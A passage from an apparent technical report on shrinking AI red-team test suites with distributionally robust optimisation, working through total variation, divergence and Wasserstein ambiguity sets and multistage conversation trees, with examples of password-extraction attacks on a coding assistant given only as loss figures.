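Because the removed weight cannot exceed ρ, the evaluator can remove exactly ρn scenarios, rounded down, from a suite of n equally weighted ones. The evaluator can therefore calculate the saving before running any tests, and the losses determine only which scenarios to remove. With a radius of 0.05, the evaluator can remove 50 scenarios from a suite of 1,000. If the 353 tasks of *SecProbe* had equal weights, the same radius would remove 17 of them and save about $240 of the $5,000 cost of one run.

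A larger radius removes more scenarios but also changes the estimate. At radius 0.5, the ten-attack suite shrinks to five scenarios and the estimate rises from 0.59 to 0.74. Someone who widens the radius to save money therefore preserves a different estimate from the one they set out to report.

The limit is strict even for scenarios that the system always passes. Suppose a system never fails in 600 of 1,000 equally weighted scenarios. At radius 0.05, an evaluator can remove any 50 of the 600 but must keep the other 550. An evaluator confident that the losses in those 550 are still zero could enter zeros without rerunning them, but the scenarios would remain in the estimate with assumed losses.

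Unequal weights can prevent any removal. Suppose scenario 10 represents ordinary use and has weight 0.4, while the nine attack scenarios share the remaining 0.6 equally. At radius 0.3, the worst-case distribution moves 0.3 of the probability away from scenario 10, which has the lowest loss, leaving it with 0.1. The other nine lose no probability, so all ten scenarios are effective. If ordinary use were split into many small scenarios, some of them could be removed, up to a total weight of 0.3.

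For a fixed system with positive nominal weights, the same sorted list determines which scenarios to remove at every radius. Removal at a larger radius starts with the scenarios removed at a smaller one and continues down the list. A suite reduced at radius 0.1 therefore preserves the estimates at 0.2 and 0.3, but one reduced at 0.3 does not preserve the estimate at 0.1. Evaluators who expect to report estimates at several radii should reduce the suite at the smallest.

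### Counts from two planning problems

Bayraksan and colleagues tested the easy-to-check conditions on two decision problems and reported the counts in their 2018 talk. The first, APL1P, is a standard power-network test problem with 1,280 scenarios. The planner chooses how much generating capacity to install before knowing demand, and buys more later if that capacity falls short. The second problem allocates Colorado River water among users near Tucson, Arizona, over 16 years, and has 200 equally likely scenarios.

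| Radius | APL1P: ineffective | APL1P: effective | APL1P: undetermined | Water: ineffective | Water: effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74 | 1,205 | 1 | 10 | 190 |
| 0.10 | 136 | 1,144 | 0 | 20 | 180 |
| 0.30 | 312 | 966 | 2 | 60 | 140 |
| 0.50 | 471 | 803 | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 804 | 466 | 10 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 1,076 | 192 | 12 | 190 | 10 |

The conditions left at most 12 of the 1,280 scenarios in APL1P undetermined at any radius, and none in the water problem.

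The water counts are exactly 200 times the radius, as the rule for equal weights predicts. They give no information about the water problem itself, but they confirm that the rule can hold in a problem with a decision, where it isn't guaranteed. The APL1P counts are not proportional to the radius because APL1P's scenarios have unequal weights. At radius 0.5, only 37% of them are ineffective.

In both problems, a scenario that became ineffective at one radius stayed ineffective at every larger radius tested. Bayraksan and colleagues also found problems where this fails. In a version of APL1P with 16 scenarios, one scenario is effective at radius 0.05, ineffective at 0.10, effective again at 0.15 and ineffective from 0.20 on. The best decision changes with the radius, and this changes the order of the costs. In a lot-sizing problem with six possible demands, a demand with no nominal weight is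 ineffective up to radius 0.90 and effective at 0.95. Tuning a system against the suite could change the order of the costs in the same way, so a developer who does this can't rely on one sorted list for every radius.

### How many scenarios each measure keeps

The size of the smallest preserving set depends heavily on the measure. The table compares the four estimates for the ten-attack suite. In the last column, n is the number of equally weighted scenarios and α is the share of the distribution in the CVaR's tail.

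| Measure | Estimate | Scenarios kept | Minimum number for n equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.335 | 10 | n |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.3 | 0.59 | 7 | n − ρn, with ρn rounded down |
| CVaR, worst 30% | 0.733 | 3 | αn, rounded up |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

At radius 0, the estimate is the mean, and every scenario with a positive weight has to stay. When the estimate is the maximum loss, keeping one scenario with the highest loss is enough.

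The CVaR keeps so few scenarios because its ambiguity set limits probabilities only from above, so any scenario's probability can fall to zero if the others can absorb it without exceeding their limits. To build a minimum preserving set, the evaluator therefore keeps scenarios in descending order of loss until their nominal probabilities total at least α. If several scenarios tie at the cutoff, the evaluator keeps those with the highest nominal probability first. Zhou and Bayraksan cite two scenario-reduction methods for risk-averse problems that use ineffective scenarios in this way.

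When scenarios are equally weighted, 5% is the share kept under CVaR but the share removed under total variation. In a suite of 1,000, the CVaR of the worst 5% therefore needs 50 scenarios, and a total variation ball of radius 0.05 needs 950.

When a tail measure is mixed with the mean, no scenario can be removed without changing the estimate. If an evaluator reports half the mean plus half the CVaR, every scenario keeps at least half its nominal weight in every worst-case distribution, so all ten attacks are effective. The total variation estimate also mixes two measures, the maximum and the CVaR, but neither depends on the lowest losses.

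Zhou and Bayraksan point to earlier work that links ineffective scenarios to strict monotonicity. A measure is strictly monotone if lowering the loss in any one scenario alone always lowers the estimate. For a fixed system, if a scenario is removable, some worst-case distribution gives it zero probability. Lowering its loss does not change the expected loss under that distribution, so the estimate stays the same and the measure is not strictly monotone.

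### Kullback-Leibler and other divergences

In the four estimates compared above, the measures with higher values keep fewer scenarios, but this is not a general rule, because two distances can give the same estimate and keep different numbers of scenarios. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common alternative to total variation, defines the distance of p from q as Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). With a radius of 0.35, it also gives an estimate of 0.59 for the ten-attack suite, but all ten scenarios are effective.

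The reason lies in the form of its worst-case distribution. Suppose the budget is binding, meaning that the radius prevents all the probability from going to the highest loss. Maximising the expected loss then involves a multiplier λ > 0 for the radius and a multiplier μ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero gives

hᵢ − λ(log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + 1) − μ = 0

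Solving for pᵢ shows that each worst-case probability is proportional to qᵢ × exp(hᵢ/λ). The exponential is always positive, so every scenario with a positive nominal probability has a positive worst-case probability and is effective.

At radius 0.35, λ is about 0.37. Scenario 1 gets about a third of the probability, and scenario 10, where the attack never succeeds, still gets about 0.03. Forcing that 0.03 to zero lowers the estimate from 0.590 to 0.578.

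Every worst-case distribution gives scenario 10 some probability, even though the ball contains distributions that give it none. Giving scenario 10 a tiny probability instead of none reduces the divergence from the ball's center very quickly, because the slope of the logarithm becomes infinite at zero. This leaves room to shift probability among the other scenarios, which can raise the expected loss by more than scenario 10 lowers it.

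The radius stops binding at log 10, or about 2.30, the smallest radius that allows all the probability to be put on scenario 1. The evaluator has to keep all ten scenarios below that radius, but only one at or above it.

Total variation and Kullback-Leibler are both φ-divergences, which measure distance as Σ qᵢ φ(pᵢ/qᵢ), where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, use φ-divergences to build ambiguity sets around scenarios that can come from observation, simulation or expert opinion. Zhou and Bayraksan credit Bayraksan and Love with classifying φ-divergences by whether they can "suppress" a scenario, giving zero probability to one with a positive nominal weight, and whether they can "pop" a scenario, giving positive probability to one with a nominal weight of zero.

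We can answer both questions from the shape of φ. If φ has an infinitely steep slope at zero, no worst-case distribution suppresses a scenario while the budget is binding. If the slope is finite, the probabilities of scenarios with low enough losses can fall to zero. Popping is possible if φ(t)/t stays finite as t grows, because a scenario with no nominal weight can then receive probability while adding only a finite amount to the divergence. The table gives the results of both tests for six divergences. We calculated the entries from the formulas rather than copying Bayraksan and Love's classification.

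| Divergence | φ(t) | Can suppress in the worst case | Can pop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½\|t − 1\| | Yes | Yes |
| Modified chi-squared | (t − 1)² | Yes | No |
| Kullback-Leibler | t log t − t + 1 | No | No |
| Reversed Kullback-Leibler | −log t + t − 1 | No | Yes |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)²/t | No | Yes |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | No | Yes |

A divergence that can reduce a scenario's weight to zero does not always let us remove scenarios. Under the modified chi-squared divergence, the worst case lowers the weight of every below-average scenario gradually, and in the ten-attack suite no weight reaches zero until the radius is about 0.76. At that radius the estimate is again 0.59, and only scenario 10 can be removed. Three balls that all give an estimate of 0.59 therefore keep seven, nine and ten scenarios.

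The last column matters when an evaluator takes the nominal weights from observed attack frequencies, because a new attack then has a nominal weight of zero. A Kullback-Leibler or modified chi-squared ball can't give that attack any probability, so it is ineffective however much harm it does, and the evaluator can remove it at any radius without changing the estimate. Under total variation, the same attack would help determine the estimate at any positive radius if its loss were the highest in the suite.

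## Exact removal when the distance between scenarios counts

Under total variation, moving a given amount of probability uses the same amount of the radius whichever two scenarios are involved. Moving 0.1 from one wording of an attack to another counts as much as moving 0.1 from ordinary use to that attack, even though an attacker can reword a prompt in seconds. Under the Wasserstein distance, the amount used also depends on how different the two scenarios are. This changes which scenarios an evaluator can remove. The evaluator can sometimes remove a harmful attack because a worse one is close to it, but may have to keep an attack that never succeeds because it is far from everything else.

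### The cost of moving probability

Suppose the evaluator has assigned a distance cᵢⱼ to every pair of scenarios. Moving an amount γᵢⱼ of probability from scenario i to scenario j costs cᵢⱼγᵢⱼ. The Wasserstein distance between the nominal weights q and another distribution p is the cost of the cheapest set of moves that turns q into p:

W(p, q) = min over γ ≥ 0 of Σ cᵢⱼγᵢⱼ, where Σⱼ γᵢⱼ = qᵢ for every i and Σᵢ γᵢⱼ = pⱼ for every j

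The first constraint requires all of scenario i's nominal weight to either stay at i or move to other scenarios. Weight that stays adds nothing to the transport distance. The second constraint sets scenario j's new probability to the sum of the weight that stays there and the weight that arrives from other scenarios. If every two different scenarios are a distance of 1 apart, the transport distance equals the amount of probability moved, so total variation is a special case.

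Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, illustrate the advantage with photographs. An analyst has only the histogram of grey levels from a low-contrast photograph taken with a poor camera. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between this histogram and the true image's is 5.05, but it is only 2.33 for a different image that is too dark to show much detail. Any Kullback-Leibler ball around the observed histogram that contains the true image's histogram therefore also contains the dark image's. The Wasserstein distances are 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, so a Wasserstein ball can include the true image's histogram and exclude the dark image's. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the probability of each grey level only with the probability of the same level, and ignores how close two shades are.

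A red-team suite may contain many wordings of the same attack. If attackers switch from one wording to another, the shift may be large in total variation but small in a Wasserstein distance that places the wordings close together.

### The price of the budget

With the Wasserstein distance, the worst-case risk estimate is the solution of a linear programme:

R = max over p, γ ≥ 0 of Σ pⱼhⱼ, where

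- Σᵢ γᵢⱼ = pⱼ for every scenario j
- Σⱼ γᵢⱼ = qᵢ for every scenario i
- Σ cᵢⱼγᵢⱼ ≤ ρ

The radius ρ, which Zhou and Bayraksan call the transportation budget, now limits probability multiplied by distance. Doubling both the budget and every distance changes nothing, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing the distances.

Every linear programme has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. When we simplify the dual here, it has one unknown, λ:

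R = min over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + Σᵢ qᵢ × maxⱼ (hⱼ − λcᵢⱼ)

The best λ is the rate at which the estimate rises as the budget grows. Moving a unit of probability from scenario i to scenario j yields a loss of hⱼ and uses cᵢⱼ of the budget, which could otherwise raise the estimate by λcᵢⱼ. A worst-case distribution therefore moves scenario i's probability only to destinations j that maximise hⱼ − λcᵢⱼ. Scenario i can be its own best destination, since leaving probability there uses no budget.

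Take the ten attacks on the coding assistant again, and suppose that attacks 1, 2 and 3 are three wordings of the same trick. The evaluator sets the distance between any two of these at 0.1 and every other distance at 1. With a budget of 0.3, the worst case builds up as follows:

1. Move all of attack 3 to attack 1. This costs 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the budget and raises the expected loss by 0.03.
2. Move all of attack 2 to attack 1, for another 0.01. The expected loss rises by 0.02.
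3. Move all of attacks 10 and 9 to attack 1, for 0.1 each. The expected loss rises by 0.09 and 0.085.
4. Spend the last 0.08 on moving most of attack 8 to attack 1, which adds 0.064.

The estimate is 0.335 + 0.289 = 0.624. The last part of the budget moved probability from a loss of 0.1 to a loss of 0.9 over a distance of 1, so λ is (0.9 − 0.1)/1 = 0.8.

Only attack 8 has its weight split between two places. Gao and Kleywegt prove that if the nominal distribution consists of equally weighted data points and a worst-case distribution exists, then some worst-case distribution splits at most one point. Their ball also allows probability to move to any possible outcome, including ones absent from the data. For a red-team suite, those would include untested prompts, whose losses the evaluator would have to assume. Zhou and Bayraksan consider only a finite list of scenarios.

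### Three classes of scenario

Zhou and Bayraksan sort scenarios by whether they can receive probability at the price λ. Scenarios count as possible destinations for their own weight.

- A scenario is **never a destination** if it is not a best destination for any scenario, including itself.
- It is a **unique destination** if it is the only best destination for at least one scenario.
- It is **one of several** if it is a best destination for some scenario, but always tied with another.

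Zhou and Bayraksan assume that the distances obey the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third scenario is never shorter than the direct route. They use this to prove that a scenario that is a best destination for any other is also one for itself. It follows that we can find a scenario's class from one number, its steepest gain:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of (hⱼ − hᵢ) / cᵢⱼ

Here sᵢ is the largest increase in loss per unit of distance from moving scenario i's weight. If sᵢ is above λ, scenario i is never a destination. If sᵢ is below λ, it is a unique destination, and if sᵢ equals λ, it is one of several. The table shows the results for the ten attacks at λ = 0.8.

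| Attack | Loss | Steepest gain | Class | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.0 | Never a destination | Ineffective |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | Never a destination | Ineffective |
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 | Never a destination | Ineffective |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | Never a destination | Ineffective |
| 7 and 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | One of several | Effective |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Unique destination | Effective |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Unique destination | Effective |
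| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Unique destination | Effective |
| 1 | 0.9 | Negative | Unique destination | Effective |

The evaluator can remove attacks 2 and 3, which succeed 70% and 60% of the time, but has to keep two attacks that succeed only 10% of the time. The worst case replaces attacks 2 and 3 with attack 1, which is nearly the same attack and succeeds more often. Both were effective under total variation with the same losses and a radius of 0.3.

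### The conditions for keeping and removing

The statuses in the table follow from two theorems by Zhou and Bayraksan. They assume a positive budget and positive nominal weights, and also cover problems with a decision x, where the losses are those at an optimal decision. Here dᵢ is the distance from scenario i to the nearest of its best destinations other than itself.

**Theorem 1.** Scenario j is effective if any of these conditions holds:

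1. ρ < qⱼcⱼₖ for every other scenario k.
2. It is a unique destination.
3. It is one of several, and ρ − Σ qᵢdᵢ < qⱼdⱼ, where the sum runs over the scenarios that are never a destination.

Under the first condition, moving all of scenario j's weight would exceed the budget, even if it went to the nearest neighbour. Under the second, leaving the weight at scenario j is the only optimal choice, so it stays there in every worst-case distribution.

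The third condition concerns the budget left after moving all the weight out of the scenarios that are never a destination. All of that weight has to move, and the sum is the least budget this can use. If the remaining budget is too small to empty scenario j, some of its weight must stay. In the example, emptying attacks 2, 3, 9 and 10 uses 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.22, which leaves 0.08. Emptying attack 7 or attack 8 would take 0.1, so both are effective.

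**Theorem 2.** Scenario j is ineffective if either of these conditions holds:

1. It is never a destination.
2. It is one of several, the worst-case distribution found gives zero probability to every scenario in that class, and an extra condition on ties holds.

A scenario that is never a destination receives no probability from other scenarios and keeps none of its own, so its probability is zero in every worst-case distribution. In the second case, another worst-case distribution might put some probability back on scenario j. This uses less of the budget but lowers the expected loss. The estimate stays the same only if using the freed budget elsewhere can recover the lost amount, at the same rate λ of expected loss per unit of budget.

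The condition on ties rules this out by leaving no use for the saved budget. It applies to every scenario i that is either one of several or never a destination. For each such scenario, at least one of these must be true: it has only one best destination apart from itself, all such destinations have the same loss, or the solution sends its weight only to the best destinations with the highest loss.

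All the scenarios that Theorem 2 identifies can be removed together, which is not true of ineffective scenarios in general. In the example, removing attacks 2, 3, 9 and 10 leaves a preserving set of six attacks.

Zhou and Bayraksan prove that the theorems hold for whichever optimal value of λ the solver returns. When several values are optimal, the theorems determine the status of every scenario. In the example, this happens at a budget of 0.02, which is exactly enough to move all the probability off attacks 2 and 3. From there, the estimate would fall by 2 per unit of budget removed and rise by 0.9 per unit added, so every λ between 0.9 and 2 is optimal. Attacks 2 and 3 are then removable, and the other eight are effective, including attack 10, which never succeeds.

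When λ is unique, scenarios in the "one of several" class can remain undetermined.

### A removable scenario with positive probability

Zhou and Bayraksan give an example with three scenarios. The losses are 1, 2 and 3, the nominal weights are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, and the budget is 0.05. The distance between two scenarios is the difference between their numbers, so scenarios 1 and 3 are 2 apart.

The nominal mean is 0.05 + 0.1 + 2.7 = 2.85. Every move to a higher loss gains exactly 1 per unit of distance, so λ is 1 and the budget of 0.05 raises the estimate to 2.90. There are many ways to spend it, including these three:

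| Move | Worst-case distribution | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 from scenario 1 to scenario 3 | 0.025, 0.05, 0.925 | 2.90 |
| 0.05 from scenario 2 to scenario 3 | 0.05, 0, 0.95 | 2.90 |
| 0.05 from scenario 1 to scenario 2 | 0, 0.10, 0.90 | 2.90 |

The second distribution shows that scenario 2 is removable, even though it keeps its full weight in the first. The third shows that scenario 1 is also removable. Under total variation, a removable scenario can have positive worst-case probability only if another scenario has the same loss. Here all three losses differ, and the tie is instead between values of hⱼ − λcᵢⱼ.

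Scenarios 1 and 2 can't be removed together. Moving all their probability to scenario 3 uses 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.15, three times the budget, so no allowed distribution would be left to evaluate.

Theorems 1 and 2 do not determine whether scenario 1 or scenario 2 can be removed. Emptying either one takes exactly 0.05, which does not exceed the budget, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply. Theorem 2 doesn't apply either, because no worst-case distribution gives zero probability to both.

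For a fixed system, a direct test settles such cases. It follows from the dual but is not one of Zhou and Bayraksan's conditions. The test applies to any set of scenarios that contains no unique destination. Each scenario in the set, and every scenario that is never a destination, sends its weight to the nearest of its best destinations outside the set. The set is removable if and only if the total cost is within the budget. In the three-scenario example, the cost is 0.05 for either scenario 1 or scenario 2 alone and 0.15 for the pair.

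Every preserving set contains all the unique destinations. If an evaluator keeps these and all the tied scenarios, the resulting set is therefore larger than the smallest preserving set by at most the number of tied scenarios.

### Results for power and freight planning

Zhou and Bayraksan tested the theorems on two optimisation problems. One was APL1P, the power-network problem with 1,280 scenarios. The other, 20TERM, comes from a freight company that positions its vehicles at the start of the day and then routes them to meet demand. It has 40 uncertain quantities and about 1.1 trillion scenarios, so Zhou and Bayraksan sampled 1,000 and weighted them equally. They solved each problem at 21 budgets, starting from zero. The table shows some of the results for APL1P.

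| Budget | Effective | Ineffective | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,280 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 1,158 | 122 | 0 |
| 280 | 1,022 | 256 | 2 |
| 360 | 834 | 444 | 2 |
| 420 | 714 | 553 | 13 |
| 500 | 400 | 878 | 2 |
| 540 | 211 | 1,069 | 0 |
| 600 | 20 | 1,260 | 0 |

The theorems never left more than 13 of the 1,280 scenarios undetermined. At a budget of 540, the "one of several" class contained 94 scenarios, and the second condition of Theorem 2 showed that all of them were ineffective.

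In 20TERM, the number of effective scenarios fell from 1,000 at budget 0 to 27 at budget 42.5. Only two scenarios were undetermined, both at budget 45, where the problem amounts to minimising the highest cost. They shared the highest cost, and the theorems could not separate them.

A larger budget leaves fewer effective scenarios because it lowers λ, the amount each further unit of budget adds to the estimate. This amount falls because the worst case first moves probability where doing so raises the estimate most per unit of budget. As λ falls, distance matters less, and high-loss scenarios become the best destinations for probability from further away. For a fixed system, the steepest gains do not depend on the budget, so more of them exceed λ as it falls. A set of scenarios that can be removed at one budget can therefore be removed at any larger one. At λ = 0, distance does not matter,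 and only scenarios with the highest loss can receive probability.

Zhou and Bayraksan then compared the two problems at budgets of 510 for APL1P and 35 for 20TERM, which left roughly 20% of scenarios effective. In 20TERM, a scenario's cost was a good guide to whether it was effective, except in a band of middling costs that included both effective and ineffective scenarios. In APL1P, cost showed whether a scenario was effective only when it was very high or very low. Over a wide range in between, a scenario of a given cost could be either.

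They attribute the difference to the distances between scenarios. In 20TERM, these distances have a mean of 44.4 and a standard deviation of 3.6, so all scenarios are about equally far apart, much as they are under total variation. In the worst case, all the probability that moves can therefore go to the most costly scenario regardless of distance, and that scenario ends up with a probability of 0.8. In APL1P, the mean is 757 and the standard deviation is 312, so probability tends to move to a costly scenario nearby, and several scenarios that are not the most costly also receive large amounts.

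The counts for 20TERM support this explanation. If every distance were exactly 44.4, a budget of ρ would act like a total variation radius of ρ/44.4, and the rule for equal weights would give the number of effective scenarios.

| Budget | Effective in 20TERM | Effective if every distance were 44.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 955 | 955 |
| 10 | 781 | 775 |
| 20 | 559 | 550 |
| 30 | 335 | 325 |
| 35 | 220 | 212 |
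| 42.5 | 27 | 43 |

The same conversion fails for APL1P. A budget of 600, which is 0.79 of the mean distance, leaves 20 scenarios effective, while total variation at radius 0.8 leaves 466. An evaluator can compute the spread of the distances before running any tests. If the spread is small, the Wasserstein distance will probably give much the same reduced suite as total variation, with less work to justify it. But two planning problems are weak evidence for a general rule, and neither resembles a set of prompts.

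### Choosing a distance between prompts

Each scenario in the planning problems is a list of numbers, so Zhou and Bayraksan could use the straight-line distance. They still had to choose how to scale the numbers. Demand in APL1P is about a thousand times larger than generator availability, so they multiplied availability by 1,000 to make both count equally.

One way to measure the distance between prompts is to use an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses embeddings to evaluate a new language model with human ratings of an older model's answers. It reweights the rated answers to match the new model's answers as closely as possible in Wasserstein distance. The evaluator has to supply both the embedding and the formula for the distance between two embeddings. *OTROPE* estimates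 an average, so its results don't show that the same distances would suit a worst-case estimate.

*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025), a paper on training language models from preferences, avoids the problem. Its Wasserstein balls contain distributions of a single number, the reward gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one, and its method never moves probability between prompts or sentences.

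Similar wording is also an imperfect guide to similar behaviour. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, compared how several language models performed on pairs of prompts from four benchmarks. They found that similar meaning can explain similar performance, but thought the models' shared failure points were a more likely explanation. Two prompts may therefore lie far apart in an embedding and still exploit the same weakness.

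Embeddings can still be useful here, because the distance has to reflect how easily real use could shift from one scenario to another and doesn't have to predict the loss. An attacker can easily reword a prompt, but building a fake website to mislead a coding assistant takes much more work. An evaluator could base the distances on estimates of that effort, but a suite of 1,000 scenarios has 499,500 pairs, so some automatic rule would have to fill in most of the distances.

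The rule also has to satisfy the assumptions behind the theorems. Distances must be symmetric, positive between different scenarios and consistent with the triangle inequality. Cosine distance, a common way to compare embeddings, breaks the last of these. For three embeddings at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, it is 0.29 for each neighbouring pair and 1 for the outer pair, so the detour is shorter than the direct route. The angle itself would be a valid distance. Two prompts with identical embeddings are a distance of zero apart, so the evaluator would have to merge them first. (Merging prompts that are merely similar introduces an error, which clustering methods can bound.)

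Wasserstein methods in general allow costs that are not true distances, and *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) deliberately uses them. An evaluator of a fixed system can also use such costs by solving the linear programme and removing the scenarios with zero probability in the solution, which requires neither theorem.

Another option is to learn the distances from data, as *Data-driven Optimal Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) proposes. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes a version that gives a high cost to moves that greatly affect performance. In a fixed suite, the extreme form of this approach makes the estimate uninformative. If the distance between two scenarios equals the difference between their losses, every upward move gains exactly 1 per unit of budget, so the estimate is the nominal mean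 plus the budget, capped at the maximum loss. The three-scenario example has distances of this kind, which is why its estimate is 2.85 + 0.05.

Whatever the method, the result depends on how distance is measured. Fonseca and Junca (2025) report that the performance of Wasserstein methods on new data, particularly in the tail, is sensitive to the norm used. The set of removable scenarios can be more sensitive than the estimate. At λ = 0.8, attack 2 is removable only if its distance from attack 1 is at most (0.9 − 0.7) / 0.8 = 0.25. If another embedding put attack 2 at a distance of 0.3 from both attack 1 and attack 3, the estimate would fall only from 0.624 to 0.612, but attack 2 would become effective.

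An evaluator who can't decide between several distances can find a preserving set for each and keep every scenario that is in at least one of these sets. A preserving set still preserves its estimate when scenarios are added, so the combined set preserves all the estimates. For the ten attacks, keeping attacks 1 to 8 preserves the estimate under both versions of the distances and under total variation at radius 0.3.

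## Tests that unfold in several steps

The methods described so far treat a scenario as a single event with a single weight, but many tests of AI systems take several steps. In a multi-turn conversation, the tester chooses each message after reading the last answer. In an agent task, where the system uses tools to reach a goal, it can encounter a new file, web page or error message at each step. The evaluator may not know how often attackers open with a given message or what they send next. A single ambiguity set over complete conversations merges these two kinds of uncertainty.

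### A worst case at every node

We can draw such a test as a tree. The root is the start of the test, and each branch from a node is one thing that can happen next, which Rahimian and colleagues call a realisation. A path runs from the root to an end point, and its nominal weight is the product of the weights along it.

Rahimian and colleagues give every node its own ambiguity set, which contains distributions over the branches leaving that node. For a fixed system, the evaluator works backwards from the measured losses:

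V(end point) = the loss measured on that path

V(node) = max over p in P(node) of Σ p(c) V(c), where c runs over the next nodes

The value at the root is the worst-case risk estimate. In the full problem, the decision-maker also chooses an action at each node, after seeing what has happened so far, and each action has a cost. A node's value is then the lowest achievable sum of that cost and the worst case over what follows.

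Suppose a tester holds two-message conversations with the coding assistant, using three openings and three follow-ups with the weights shown in brackets. Each loss is the share of conversations in which the assistant reveals the password, and the radius is 0.3 in total variation at every node.

| Opening | Plain request (0.4) | Administrator claim (0.3) | Unrelated task (0.3) | Worst case after this opening |
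|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password question (0.4) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Login bug (0.3) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Small talk (0.3) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 |

1. After each opening, the worst case moves all 0.3 from the unrelated task to the administrator claim. For the login bug, this gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.82.
2. At the root, the three openings now have values of 0.46, 0.82 and 0.40. The worst case moves all 0.3 from small talk to the login bug.
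3. The estimate is 0.4 × 0.46 + 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.676.

A single ball of radius 0.3 over the nine complete conversations gives a lower estimate, 0.634. The nested version allows a shift of 0.3 at the first message and another 0.3 after it, so its worst-case distribution is 0.51 away from the nominal path weights. In general, a radius of ρ at each of k steps allows a total shift of up to 1 − (1 − ρ)^k. Ten steps at radius 0.05 allow up to 0.40, so a radius that seems cautious for one message can allow a large total shift over a long task.

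Rahimian and colleagues also nest the worst cases because, with a single ambiguity set over complete paths, the best plan today may include later steps that the decision-maker would no longer choose on reaching them. A formulation that avoids this is called time consistent. The single-set problem is time consistent only if its risk measure splits into a sequence of one-step measures and is strictly monotone, but then no scenario can be removed. They avoid this conflict by nesting the worst cases and considering only policies that are optimal at every node.

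### Effective paths and conditionally effective realisations

Rahimian and colleagues give separate definitions for a complete path through the tree that affects the estimate and for a single realisation that matters given what came before it.

- **Effective path.** Force the probability of the path's last realisation to zero, and leave every other ambiguity set as it was. The path is effective if the value at the root falls.
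- **Conditionally effective realisation.** Force the realisation's probability to zero at the node where it branches off. It is conditionally effective if the value at that node falls.

The first definition changes only the last step because forcing an earlier realisation to zero would also remove every other path through it.

One conversation opens with small talk and continues with the administrator claim. Removing this follow-up lowers the worst case after that opening from 0.40 to 0.07, so the follow-up is conditionally effective. But the worst case at the root gives small talk no probability, so the overall estimate stays at 0.676 and the path is ineffective.

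The password question followed by the same claim has a lower loss, 0.5 instead of 0.6, but this path is effective because removing it lowers the worst case after the password question from 0.46 to 0.31, and the overall estimate to 0.643. An evaluator who kept the conversations with the highest losses would therefore keep the wrong ones. Homem-de-Mello and colleagues give the same warning about multistage problems in general.

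### From single steps to whole paths

The main theorem of Rahimian and colleagues connects the two definitions under total variation. The evaluator goes to each node and applies the single-stage conditions to its branches, using the worst-case value of each next node in place of a loss. The results along a path then determine its status:

- If the conditions show that every realisation on the path is conditionally effective, the path is effective.
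- If they show that at least one is conditionally ineffective, the path is ineffective.
- If they find none ineffective but leave at least one undetermined, the path is undetermined.

For a fixed system and any distance, removing a path whose last realisation is conditionally effective lowers the value of the node before it. This lowers the value one step further back only if every worst-case distribution there gives the affected node some probability, which is the same condition that makes a realisation effective. The reduction therefore reaches the root if and only if every step is effective.

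Decisions make the second part of the theorem harder to prove, because removing a path might change which earlier decisions are best. Rahimian and colleagues keep the original decisions up to the last ineffective step on the path and optimise again after it. They show that the worst-case distribution at the node before that step does not change, since removal only lowers the value of a branch that already had zero probability. The earlier decisions therefore remain optimal.

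The theorem needs the condition that some allowed distribution remains when the last realisation's weight is forced to zero. An earlier talk, Bayraksan, Rahimian and Homem-de-Mello (2019), *Effective Scenarios in Multistage Distributionally Robust Optimization with Total Variation Distance*, includes this condition, but the theorem's statement in the later paper does not. After small talk, the plain request has a weight of 0.4, more than the radius of 0.3. Forcing it to zero leaves no allowed distribution at that node, so the path counts as effective by definition, even though the estimate never uses it.

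An evaluator can avoid this problem by removing the whole branch where it begins. Setting the probability of small talk to zero at the root moves 0.3 of probability, which the radius allows, and the estimate stays at 0.676. The evaluator can also remove the unrelated task after each of the other two openings. That leaves four of the nine conversations, while the single ball of radius 0.3 would require seven. If the evaluator can save the assistant's state after each opening, one pass through the reduced tree takes six messages, compared with twelve for the full tree.

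### How many paths remain

Rahimian and colleagues tested their conditions on a version of the Colorado River problem with a 26-year horizon and two uncertain steps. At each step, water supply is low or high, demand is low or high, and a wastewater treatment plant is working or disrupted. This gives eight equally likely realisations per node and 64 paths. The conditions determined the status of every path at all 21 radii tested. The counts below follow from the paper's description of the effective paths.

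| Radius at each node | Effective in the first step | Effective in the second step | Effective paths | Share of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Low supply or high demand | High demand or disrupted plant | 36 | 56% |
| 0.50 | High demand | High demand | 16 | 25% |
| 0.80 | Low supply and high demand | Low supply and high demand | 4 | 6% |
| 1.00 | Low supply, high demand and disrupted plant | The same | 1 | 2% |

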